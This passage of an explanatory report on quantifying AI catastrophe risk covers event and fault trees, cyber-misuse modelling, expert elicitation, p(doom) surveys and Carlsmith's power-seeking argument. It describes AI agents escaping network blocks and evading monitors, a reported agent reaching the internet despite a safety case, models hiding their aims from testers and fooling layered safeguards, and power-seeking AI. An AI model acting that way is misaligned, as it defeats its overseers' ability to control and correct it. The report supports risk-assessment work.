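A run's outcome is best written as a probability distribution, because the company needs both ends of it. In the example, suppose the model has to score at least 50 percent to be worth finishing, and crosses a capability threshold at 70. The central forecast is 57. The standard deviation of 0.02 in the loss contributes 4 points of uncertainty. The step from loss to ability adds perhaps 6 more, close to the average error that Patel and colleagues found. Independent errors combine as the root of the sum of their squares, so the total is

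√(4² + 6²) = 7.2 points.

The table compares this forecast with two wider ones that have the same centre. The second allows for breaks like those of 2026 and 2024 by adding a 10 percent chance that the whole forecast should be 15 points higher and a 10 percent chance that it should be 15 points lower. The third doubles the error in the step from loss to ability.

| Forecast | 90% interval for the score | Chance of at least 50 | Chance of at least 70 |
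|---|---|---|---|
| Ability error of 6 points | 45 to 69 | 83% | 4% |
| The same, with possible breaks in the trend | 40 to 74 | 78% | 9% |
| Ability error of 12 points | 36 to 78 | 71% | 15% |

The chance of success changes little across the three forecasts, and training is worthwhile under all of them, but the chance of crossing the threshold roughly quadruples. Suppose extra protection against theft costs 3, and that without it a model above the threshold would add 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, an expected loss of 40. The protection is worth buying if the chance of crossing the threshold is above 3/40, or 7.5 percent, so the company should buy it under the second and third forecasts but not the first.

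A company can set the width of a prediction interval from its own past runs. For loss, *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) describes fitting the curve to smaller runs, predicting larger ones that are already complete, and using the spread of the errors as the interval. A common alternative, refitting the curve to random samples of the data, gives intervals that are too narrow because it measures the uncertainty in the curve but not how far new runs scatter around it. For benchmark scores, *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes most of the width to this kind of scatter, so a more precise curve would narrow the interval only a little.

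Past errors are a fair guide only if the next run resembles the earlier ones, and frontier runs often use new methods at a new scale. The second or third row is therefore easier to defend than the first. Checkpoints won't narrow the forecast much unless the developer also tests their capabilities. Even if the developer knew the final loss exactly, the first interval would shrink only from 45–69 to 47–67, because most of the uncertainty is about how capable the model will be at a given loss.

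## How can the chance of serious harm be estimated?

The worked example took as given a 2 percent risk of serious harm from releasing a model. A real company has to estimate that risk without a record of past AI catastrophes. It can count smaller events, such as missed alarms or successful hacks, and calculate how likely they are to combine into something worse. Where it can't count those, it has to ask experts. The less data a method uses, the more the estimate depends on whom the company asks and how it words the question.

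### Event trees and fault trees

Engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries estimate the chance of rare accidents with probabilistic risk assessment. They divide an accident into smaller failures, find out how often each one happens, and combine the probabilities. The two main tools are event trees and fault trees. They were first used on a large scale in the US government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026).

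An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what happens next. Suppose AI agents in a company's training exercises try to reach the internet 50 times a year. The network block stops 98 percent of the attempts, so one a year gets through. The monitoring system notices 90 percent of the agents that get through, and staff respond in time to 95 percent of its alerts. An agent that gets past the block therefore stays loose with probability

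0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145.

The company should expect 0.145 uncontrolled escapes a year, or about one every seven years.

A fault tree starts with the accident and works back to its causes. An uncontrolled escape requires the block to fail and the response to fail. The response fails if the monitor misses the agent or the staff are too slow. Where an accident needs both of two independent failures (an AND gate), engineers multiply their probabilities. Where either failure is enough (an OR gate), they use

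P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B),

which for the response is 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.005 = 0.145. Each attempt then has a 0.02 × 0.145 = 0.29 percent chance of becoming an uncontrolled escape, and 50 attempts again give 0.145 a year.

The fault tree makes it easy to compare repairs. Halving the block's failure rate would halve the number of escapes. Halving the monitor's misses would reduce escapes by a third, and halving the slow responses would reduce them by about 15 percent.

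A company can measure most of these rates by staging attacks on its own defences, as OpenAI did in September 2026. But multiplying the rates gives the right answer only if the failures are independent. If one in ten of the agents that beat the block used stolen passwords both to do so and to switch off the monitor, there would be 0.23 escapes a year instead of 0.145.

Failures missing from the tree are a bigger problem. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and circuit breakers, and look up how often each one fails. A neural network has no such parts, and an AI system can fail in ways its developers never considered. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, compare assessing the risks of AI to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while it runs.

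Their adaptation therefore begins with a systematic search for hazards. Assessors go through the system's capabilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They consider how the system could cause harm both by doing something well and by doing something badly. They then trace paths forward from the system to possible harms, and backward from those harms to whatever would make them possible.

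The assessors also place each likelihood in a broad band, such as 1 to 10 percent. They combine the bands by multiplying the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it, and the chance that harm follows, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues explain in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Suppose the first chance is between 10 and 100 percent and the other two are each between 1 and 10 percent. The risk is then between 0.001 and 1 percent. That is a thousandfold range, but even its upper end is below the 4.8 percent break-even risk for release in the worked example.

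The company would still have to add the risks from every other path. Murray and colleagues warn that searching for all of them can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

### From test scores to damage

The alternative is to model a few scenarios in detail. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) did this for cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study led by SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. They estimated in six steps how much AI adds to the yearly damage.

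The team first chose nine scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method. The scenarios range from an amateur who diverts a company's payments with phishing emails to a state that steals secrets with custom malware. The team favoured attacks that are already common and dropped ones that were unrealistic or that AI would hardly help with.

The second step was to divide each scenario into factors that someone could estimate:

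expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The chance that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the chances that each step works. The team took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 things attackers do, such as getting into a network, stealing passwords and moving between machines. For each step that a scenario requires, they estimated the chance that it works, given that the previous one did.

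In the third step, the team set a baseline without AI, using crime statistics, security companies' reports and past cases. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5 percent of attempts succeed, and each successful attempt costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is then $20 million a year.

In the fourth step, the team chose two sets of hacking tests as indicators of what an AI model can do. Cybench has 40 competition puzzles, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. Neither tests whether a model can trick people, although several of the scenarios depend on that.

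The fifth step was to estimate how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. If AI raised the number of groups in the invented example to 130, the attempts per group to 24, the success rate to 8 percent and the damage per successful attack to $250,000, the yearly total would be $62.4 million. Each factor rises by at most 60 percent, but together the increases more than triple the yearly total.

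For the sixth step, the team ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which replaces each single number with a random draw from a range. The computer picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies them. It does this many times, and the results form a distribution of possible damage. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the team used a curve whose average is

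(a + 4m + b) / 6,

where a and b are its lowest and highest values and m is the most likely one. An expert who thinks 100 groups most likely, but whose curve runs from 50 to 600, therefore has an average of 175. A simulation based only on best guesses would miss this difference.

### What the cyber study found

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine of them estimated the factors for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. That one scenario required 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds, with ranges and reasons. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five different kinds of expert. A human expert then checked its answers for implausible values.

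The best AI models of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. Models able to solve all the test tasks would raise it much further. That second case is probably closer to the present, since OpenAI's Astra has reached the company's Critical level in cybersecurity. No single factor explained the increases across the scenarios.

In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI seemed to reduce the damage. The language model's rationale was that current tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But at least part of the reduction is an artefact of the method, because the model's ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

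The team could compare the language model's estimates with the human experts' only on the ransomware scenario. The model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. These differences multiply, so the experts' estimates of the increase in total damage were sometimes more than ten times the model's. The model also sometimes predicted less damage from a more capable AI, which makes no sense when the stronger AI can do everything the weaker one can. If its estimates are also too low in the other scenarios, the study understates how much damage AI adds.

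The human estimates have problems too. A few very high possibilities pulled the average above the middle half of the results. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of the baseline without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers in decisions for now.

Even good estimates of ordinary attacks can miss most of the damage if rare attacks are much worse. Suppose 999 attacks cost $200,000 each and one costs $1 billion. The average is about $1.2 million, six times the average of the other 999. Experts find such extremes hard to judge intuitively, and the team suggests modelling them separately.

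The study also assumes that attackers can use all of the AI's capabilities and that defenders don't respond. A company deciding on a release would have to change both assumptions. In the invented example, AI adds $42.4 million a year in harm. If the company's safeguards denied the model's help to four in five attackers, that would fall to roughly $8.5 million. The company could weigh this figure, unlike a test score, against the benefit of release.

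### Getting probabilities from experts

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists. The SaferAI team used a version called the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Each expert studies the evidence and makes a private estimate. The experts then discuss why their estimates differ so that they can share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, but they don't have to agree. Each expert then makes a final private estimate, and the organisers combine these final estimates mathematically.

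The team had tried this on a smaller scale in March 2025. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts about one step of an attack on a large company, creating working malware. They told the experts that a criminal group would succeed at this step 25 percent of the time without AI, then showed them five Cybench tasks that had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours to solve. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success with a model that could solve that task but nothing harder.

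The estimate rose to 30–35 percent for the models of the time, and to 40–65 percent for a model that could solve all of Cybench. If nothing else about the attack changed, the second range would mean 1.6 to 2.6 times as much expected damage.

The experts had only 15 minutes per task, and seven of them answered every question. The researchers excluded the responses of two experts who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The results are therefore better evidence that the method can work than that any particular percentage is right.

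How the organisers combine the estimates can change the decision. Suppose three experts put a risk at 0.1, 1 and 10 percent. The median is 1 percent and the ordinary average is 3.7 percent. At a gate with a break-even risk of 2.4 percent, like internal deployment in the worked example, the company should go ahead if it uses the median and stop if it uses the average. The average is the right choice if each expert is equally likely to be correct, because a one-in-three chance that the risk is 10 percent contributes 3.3 percentage points by itself. The median ignores how high the highest estimate is, which is sensible if that expert has made a mistake but dangerous otherwise.

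An organiser might want to give more weight to experts with better records, such as those who are well calibrated, meaning that events they call 10 percent likely happen about 10 percent of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts that 169 people made in 2022. On 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025, specialists and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record) were about equally accurate, so these results give no reason to prefer either group's view of the long-term danger.

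Checking forecasts of rare events would take far more than 38 questions. Even with 300 resolved questions, which nobody has about AI catastrophes, correct forecasts could look too high. If 300 independent events each have a 1 percent chance of happening, there is a 5 percent chance that none of them happens.

Experts also make predictable mistakes. They tend to report the most likely value when the analyst needs the average. An expert who reviews a finished model may stay too close to its numbers, which psychologists call anchoring. Some experts are also badly overconfident. In the ransomware scenario, the researchers checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was far from the group's. The correlation between the width of the range and the distance from the group's guess was 0.8 for one expert and only 0.08 for another.

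More discussion can't remove all the uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts about AI came from disagreement between experts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if they all agreed.

The wording of a question can matter as much as the choice of experts. The same panel predicted that 23 percent of its members would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. According to a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the organisers first reported this as a 23 percent probability of rapid progress, then corrected it after readers objected. The two claims differ because someone certain that exactly 23 percent of the panel would choose that scenario would also be certain that most of the panel would not.

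Language models are cheaper than experts and available immediately, but using them to estimate the danger of AI is partly circular. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable models might recognise this kind of task and bias their answers. Policymakers may also be reluctant to accept a machine's estimate, even if it is as accurate as a person's.

### Estimates of catastrophe as a whole

The chance of losing control of advanced AI is the hardest to estimate, because there is no agreed list of steps that would lead to it. Most published figures are overall judgements, often called "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

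The largest survey in common use, Grace and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), covered 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Its organiser, who has run the survey four times since 2016, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust its methods are. A survey in February 2026 covered 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk research.

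The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* compares the views of 22 people who disagree strongly, some of them specialists worried about AI and the rest mostly sceptical superforecasters. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives mid-2026 results for a less extreme kind of event. Well-known people have also given figures, including Amodei in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

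| Who | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Irreversible AI takeover | 18 months of full-speed development after AI can do all coding | 75% |
| AI safety leaders (median) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | Before 2100 | 25% |
| Amodei, in Axios | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, worried specialists | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | By 2100 | 20% |
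| AI researchers (median) | An outcome as bad as human extinction | None given | About 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, sceptics | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.12% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel (median) | One AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | By the end of 2050 | 62% |

These seven figures average about 30 percent, but that isn't the probability of any one outcome, because they cover different ones. An accident with 50 deaths would count only towards the last figure. The safety leaders' figure also includes nuclear war and pandemics unrelated to AI.

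The figures also depend on different conditions. The AI Futures Project's illustrative 75 percent applies only if companies develop AI at full speed through the most dangerous period. Someone could accept it, think there is a 27 percent chance that this happens before 2100, and ignore every other route to catastrophe. Their overall estimate would be

0.27 × 0.75 = 20 percent,

the same as the worried specialists'. The two figures look contradictory, but one person can hold both.

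Even people who answer the same question may have different events in mind. One of the safety leaders put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. Individual answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent.

Different definitions explain only part of the gap between estimates. The worried specialists and the sceptics considered the same event over the same period, and their estimates still differ by a factor of about 170. Averaging them to 10 percent would hide that disagreement behind a figure neither side believes.

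Survey results also depend on who takes part. People who think AI is very dangerous are more likely to work on AI safety, so a survey of leaders in that field will probably give a higher figure than a survey of AI researchers in general. Famous individuals are an even less representative sample. Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20 percent, and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99 percent or more.

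These figures cover the actions of every developer over years or decades, so they cannot be used as the risk of a single release. An overall estimate is still useful as a check. A company that puts the added risk of each release at 1 in a billion, but expects a 20 percent chance of catastrophe from the industry as a whole, should be able to explain where the rest of the risk comes from.

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

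A calculation can be correct and still rest on a false assumption. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why this matters most for very small risks. If A means that the argument behind an estimate is sound, the probability of a catastrophe X is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose an analyst calculates a risk of one in a million. There is a 1 percent chance that the argument is flawed, and if it is, the risk is 1 percent. The total is

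0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000101,

or about one in 10,000. Nearly all of this comes from the possibility of a mistake, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change it.

Mistakes of this kind happen even in careful work. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear bomb assumed that one form of lithium in it would not add to the explosion. It did, and the blast was about two and a half times as powerful as they predicted. In AI, the chance of a flawed argument is probably well above 1 percent. OpenAI's safety case for resuming training in August 2026 assumed that its agents could not reach the live internet, but one reached it within weeks.

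This makes it very hard to hold AI to a limit of one in a million. Even if the calculated risk were zero, a developer in this example could meet that limit only if the chance of a flaw was below 1 in 10,000. A second argument that doesn't depend on the first would help. If each argument has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, the flaws are independent, and either argument, if sound, would keep the risk at one in a million, the total risk falls to about two in a million. Two arguments that both assume the monitoring works would help much less.

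Correcting for a possible flaw in the calculation makes much less difference when the calculated risk is already large. Suppose the calculated risk is 2 percent, with a 1 percent chance that the calculation is flawed and a 50 percent risk if it is. The corrected risk is only about 2.5 percent.

### What nobody can yet check

Jackson and colleagues discussed the state of these methods with 22 specialists at a workshop. They concluded that there is no consensus on good practice, although the EU already asks companies for "state of the art" risk modelling in its code of practice.

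The most difficult problem is checking a risk model against real events. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but people build a model of AI catastrophe to prevent the event that would test it. Researchers can still check some parts of the model. For example, they can randomly assign novices to two groups, give both the same hacking challenge, let only one group use an AI model, and compare the difference in results with what the risk model assumes for that step. They can also vary each input to see which ones most affect the estimate.

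A risk model also covers only the scenarios its makers thought of and had time to study. The nine cyber scenarios leave out many other attacks, and almost no comparable models exist for losing control of AI. The total risk from such a set of scenarios is best read as a lower bound.

The factors in a model are also likely to move together. A model that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too. Five factors have 10 pairs that might be related, and ten factors have 45, so most analysts assume the factors are independent even though they rarely have good reason to. Adding detail can therefore make a model less reliable, because each new factor brings more relationships that nobody has measured. (Multiplying a long chain of probabilities can also bias the result in other ways.)

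The workshop's participants expected the field to need several different models instead of a single perfect one. Two models may give very different estimates of yearly damage but the same ranking of safeguards, with better monitoring reducing the damage more than stricter access rules would. A company choosing between those two safeguards could use that ranking without knowing which damage estimate is right.

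### Deciding with a range

As with the coding model in the first example, experts don't have to settle on one probability if every value in their range favours the same action. In the worked example, if the release risk is q, immediate release is worth 100 − 2,100q. A pause that halves the risk and cuts the benefit to 90 makes release worth

90 × (1 − q/2) − 2,000 × q/2 = 90 − 1,045q.

The pause is better than immediate release if q is above about 0.95 percent, and better than cancelling if q is below about 8.6 percent. An assessor who puts the risk at 1 percent and one who puts it at 8 percent should therefore both recommend the pause.

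If the range crosses one of these limits, the company needs to average over the range or gather more evidence. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 3 or 20 percent. The average is 11.5 percent, so the company should cancel if it has to decide now. Finding out which figure is right would be worth up to about 29, because if the risk is 3 percent, the company could pause and then release.

An incomplete estimate can justify stopping more easily than going ahead, because the dangers it leaves out can only raise the total. If the estimated risk from the cyber scenarios alone is above 8.6 percent, the company should cancel without waiting for the other estimates. If it is 0.5 percent, the company doesn't yet know enough to release the model, because the other dangers could push the total past either limit.

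## Does multiplying the probabilities of stages give the wrong answer?

Staged decision models, event trees and attack scenarios all multiply the probabilities of successive steps. The chance that a whole chain of events happens is

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁).

This equation is true whether or not the events are related. Every factor after P(A₁) is a conditional probability, like the numbers at the circles of a decision tree. Mistakes come from replacing these probabilities with other numbers, or from using the equation to find something other than the probability that all the events happen.

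Suppose a company believes that six things would have to go wrong for the release in the worked example to end in catastrophe, and it puts each at 60 percent. The product is

0.6⁶ = 4.7 percent.

This is just below the break-even risk of 4.8 percent, so a company that could only release or cancel would release. But suppose the first step is that the model hides its real aims during testing. A model that manages this is probably more capable and less trustworthy than the company thought, so the later steps become more likely too. If each of them rises to 80 percent, the risk is

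0.6 × 0.8⁵ = 19.7 percent,

and releasing the model is worth about −313. Each 60 percent may have been a fair estimate of that step considered alone, but the calculation needed the chance of the step in a world where the earlier ones had already happened.

### The six stages of Donald Trump's nomination

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example, in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination: "free-for-all", "heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "winnowing", "delegate accumulation" and "endgame". He gave Trump at best a 50 percent chance at each, which multiplies to about 2 percent.

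By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75 percent. Trump's victory alone doesn't show that 2 percent was wrong, since unlikely things sometimes happen. The gap between 25 and 75 percent is better evidence of a mistake. Silver's team had compared Trump to weak earlier candidates such as Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, according to Morris (2016). A candidate like that would rarely survive four stages, so anyone imagining Trump past the fourth should have imagined a much stronger candidate. (The comparison is a little unfair to Silver, because the markets also knew how Trump had won the earlier stages.)

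Silver later said that he had "acted like a pundit" and had not built a real statistical model. *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (Wang, 2016) discusses Silver's suggestion that 10 to 12 percent would have been a better starting estimate. An average of about 70 percent per stage, instead of 50, would give that estimate.

One of the three problems Yudkowsky identifies with such forecasts is that people update too little on the earlier stages, even when they know that the probabilities should be conditional. People find it hard to imagine being surprised four times and to revise their beliefs as much as four real surprises would require.

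People are also reluctant to give probabilities close to 0 or 100 percent. If an event has a 90 percent chance and an analyst divides it into six steps, the steps have to average 98.3 percent. An analyst who considers anything above 90 percent overconfident will get at most 53 percent for the event. Adding more steps lowers the answer further, which gives a sceptic a reason to keep adding them. But the reluctance can make a risk look too large. If two steps each have a true chance of 1 in 1,000 and an analyst won't go below 1 in 100, the product will be at least 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in a million.

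Finally, a chain leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a contested convention, so he never had to get through the sixth stage as Silver had described it. An AI model could likewise cause a catastrophe without hiding its aims, if a thief stole the weights and misused them. The product of the six steps may correctly estimate the probability of one route and still be far below the total risk.

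### When dividing an event into steps works

Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should use the method. One of his examples was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that his probabilities had been conditional and that he knew of no other route to success likely enough to matter. He had also wanted cryonics to work, so he had no motive to add stages. He conceded that it is hard to update fully on imagined events, and that his first version had included so many "other" ways to fail that together they came to 75 percent.

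Kaufman still thinks the method is usually better than a single guess, because it makes people think through each step. He notes that businesses successfully use it to predict how many website visitors will buy something. But that example avoids the main difficulty, which is estimating the conditional probabilities. A shop can measure them directly by counting how many of the people who put something in their basket go on to pay. Drug companies can do the same, because only drugs that got through Phase II enter Phase III, but nobody can count how often AI models that deceived their testers went on to escape.

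There is also a reverse error, which makes a danger look too likely. Suppose an analyst lists ten independent routes to catastrophe and gives each a modest-sounding 3 percent. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 26 percent.

If the true probability of each route were 0.5 percent, the total would be about 5 percent. Few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between 3 and 0.5 percent, so a long list of dangers can mislead as much as a long list of obstacles.

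### Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used a chain of this kind to estimate the risk from AI systems that try to gain power over people. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could achieve by gaining power. He gives six premises about what will happen by 2070, each conditional on the ones before:

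1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems (65 percent).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80 percent).
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use (40 percent).
4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage (65 percent).
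5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 percent).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be (95 percent).

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for his premises gives about 5 percent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Raising the probabilities of the third and fifth premises from 40 to 57 percent alone would double the product.

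Carlsmith warned about the same problems as Yudkowsky: people may treat the premises as less related than they are, adding premises tends to lower the product, and a catastrophe could happen even if one premise were false. Because of the last problem, he treats the product as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. But he chose those figures to be consistent with the originals, so the agreement is only weak evidence that the number of premises made no difference.

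His other tests suggest that the 5 percent is very uncertain. Low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent with his mood. He also had reasons to suspect that his estimate was too high, since detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

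Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, put the three premises of the short version at 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent, and thought even that was probably too low. He argued, and Carlsmith agreed, that if the first few stages someone predicted come true, that person probably understands the subject, so the remaining stages deserve more confidence.

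Soares and Carlsmith disagreed about which outcome requires many conditions to hold. Soares thinks several things must all go right for humanity to survive, so one should multiply the probabilities of those things. In the terms of *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, Carlsmith's model is conjunctive, because the catastrophe needs every condition to hold, and Soares's is disjunctive, because any one of several conditions could cause it. Carlsmith replied that some claims really do need many things to happen, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark. He also doubted that survival strictly requires everything on Soares's list, since even a fairly incompetent research community might solve an easy version of the problem.

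Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Carlsmith worked, asked other people to review the argument and later funded a review by 21 superforecasters. Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* describes both efforts. The table gives some of the reviewers' answers in percent, with the product of the six premise probabilities in each row beside the overall estimate.

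| Who | Possible by 2070 | Incentives | Alignment hard | $1 trillion of damage | Loss of power | Catastrophe | Product | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 44 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 | 30 |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 0.2 | 1 |
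| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |

The highest overall estimate is more than three million times the lowest, and mistakes in multiplying can't explain most of that gap. The philosopher David Thorstad's figure is so low mainly because he gives the third premise 0.1 percent and the fifth 0.5 percent. He argues for his scepticism in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which examines the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek power, and concludes that its leading defences are too weak to support the case for catastrophe. Someone who wants to change his estimate has to answer that argument, because shortening the chain would make little difference.

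### Safeguards that fail together

Developers use several safeguards because none is reliable enough alone. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe two extreme cases. If ten safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time, independently, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10 percent, which is worse than using a single safeguard that fails 1 percent of the time.

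Real safeguards fall between these extremes, but a small common weakness is enough to spoil the product. Suppose a company trains its model to refuse harmful requests, tests it before release and has another AI monitor it afterwards. Each layer fails to stop a dangerous model 10 percent of the time, so the product suggests that all three fail in 0.1 percent of cases. Now suppose that 2 percent of dangerous models have a misalignment that nobody detects, and that these models can fake good behaviour in training, pass the test and fool the monitor. To keep each layer's overall failure rate at 10 percent, it must fail for about 8.2 percent of the other dangerous models. The chance that all three fail is then

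0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ = 2.05 percent,

about 20 times the product. A fourth layer with the same weakness would lower this only to 2.00 percent. A layer that fails half the time, but for unrelated reasons, would lower it to about 1.03 percent. The company should therefore prefer the less reliable layer.

Testing each layer separately would not reveal the problem, because each would still show a failure rate of 10 percent. The company has to try to get past all of them at once. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found that two AI reviewers that each missed 10.5 percent of dangerous actions missed 5.2 percent together, not the 1.1 percent that multiplying predicts. When a reviewer was paired with a fixed set of rules, the combined miss rate was close to the one that multiplying predicts.

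Dung and Mai looked for common weaknesses in seven methods of making AI models safe. The methods that are easiest to add to current training, such as rewarding answers that people or other AI models approve of, had almost all the same weaknesses. Five of the seven methods could fail if models learn early in training to pretend to share their developers' aims. One exception is debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, although the two might collude. The other is an AI designed to explain the world without pursuing goals of its own, which would probably be less capable than its competitors. The analysis is theoretical and tentative, and it leaves out monitoring and safety tests. Still, it gives a company reason to ask what could defeat all its safeguards at once before it multiplies their failure rates.

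### Correcting and checking the product

If one underlying fact affects many steps, an analyst can include it in the model. Carlsmith suggested this for the Trump forecast: if the outcome depended mostly on whether Trump was a very effective campaigner, the forecast should have started with the probability of that. In the six-step AI example, suppose there is an even chance that alignment is hard. If it is, each step has a 90 percent chance, and if it isn't, each has a 30 percent chance. Every step still has a 60 percent chance on average, but the chance of all six is

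0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.3⁶ = 26.6 percent,

compared with 4.7 percent when the analyst multiplies the averages.

The same calculation applies to combining experts. If one expert gives each of six steps 90 percent and another gives each 30 percent, averaging their answers at each step and then multiplying produces 4.7 percent. Multiplying each expert's answers first and then averaging the two results produces 26.6 percent, which is the right figure if either expert is equally likely to be correct. The difference matters for Carlsmith's reviewers because a general outlook probably influences many of their answers. Kokotajlo is above Carlsmith on all six premises, and Garfinkel is at or below him on all six. The superforecasters are an exception, with higher figures than Carlsmith on the first three premises and lower ones on the rest.

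An analyst can include a common cause only after thinking of it, so it also helps to break the same risk down in a second way. Suppose a manager says that a catastrophe needs three things to go wrong, each with a 50 percent chance, which makes the risk 12.5 percent. The manager then says that avoiding a catastrophe needs three things to go right, also at 50 percent each, which makes the risk 87.5 percent. These answers contradict each other, and the manager probably said 50 percent each time for lack of a better estimate. Comparing the two lists may show that some items on one of them aren't necessary.

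Another check is to compare the product with an overall estimate made without the chain. The superforecasters' overall estimate of 1 percent is five times the product of their answers. The product of a group's median answers doesn't generally equal the median of its members' products, which may explain part of the gap. But this can't explain why Kokotajlo's overall estimate is also well above the product of his own answers. Lifland's two figures agree, but he gave 35 to 40 percent for an existential catastrophe through AI by any route, so he thought the six premises left out some of the danger.

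An overall estimate isn't necessarily more accurate than the product of the stage probabilities, but a company can still use the difference between them. In the worked example, a product of 2 percent and an overall estimate of 7 percent both favour pausing. An overall estimate of 15 percent would favour cancelling, and the company should then find out which stage or missing route explains the gap before it releases the model.

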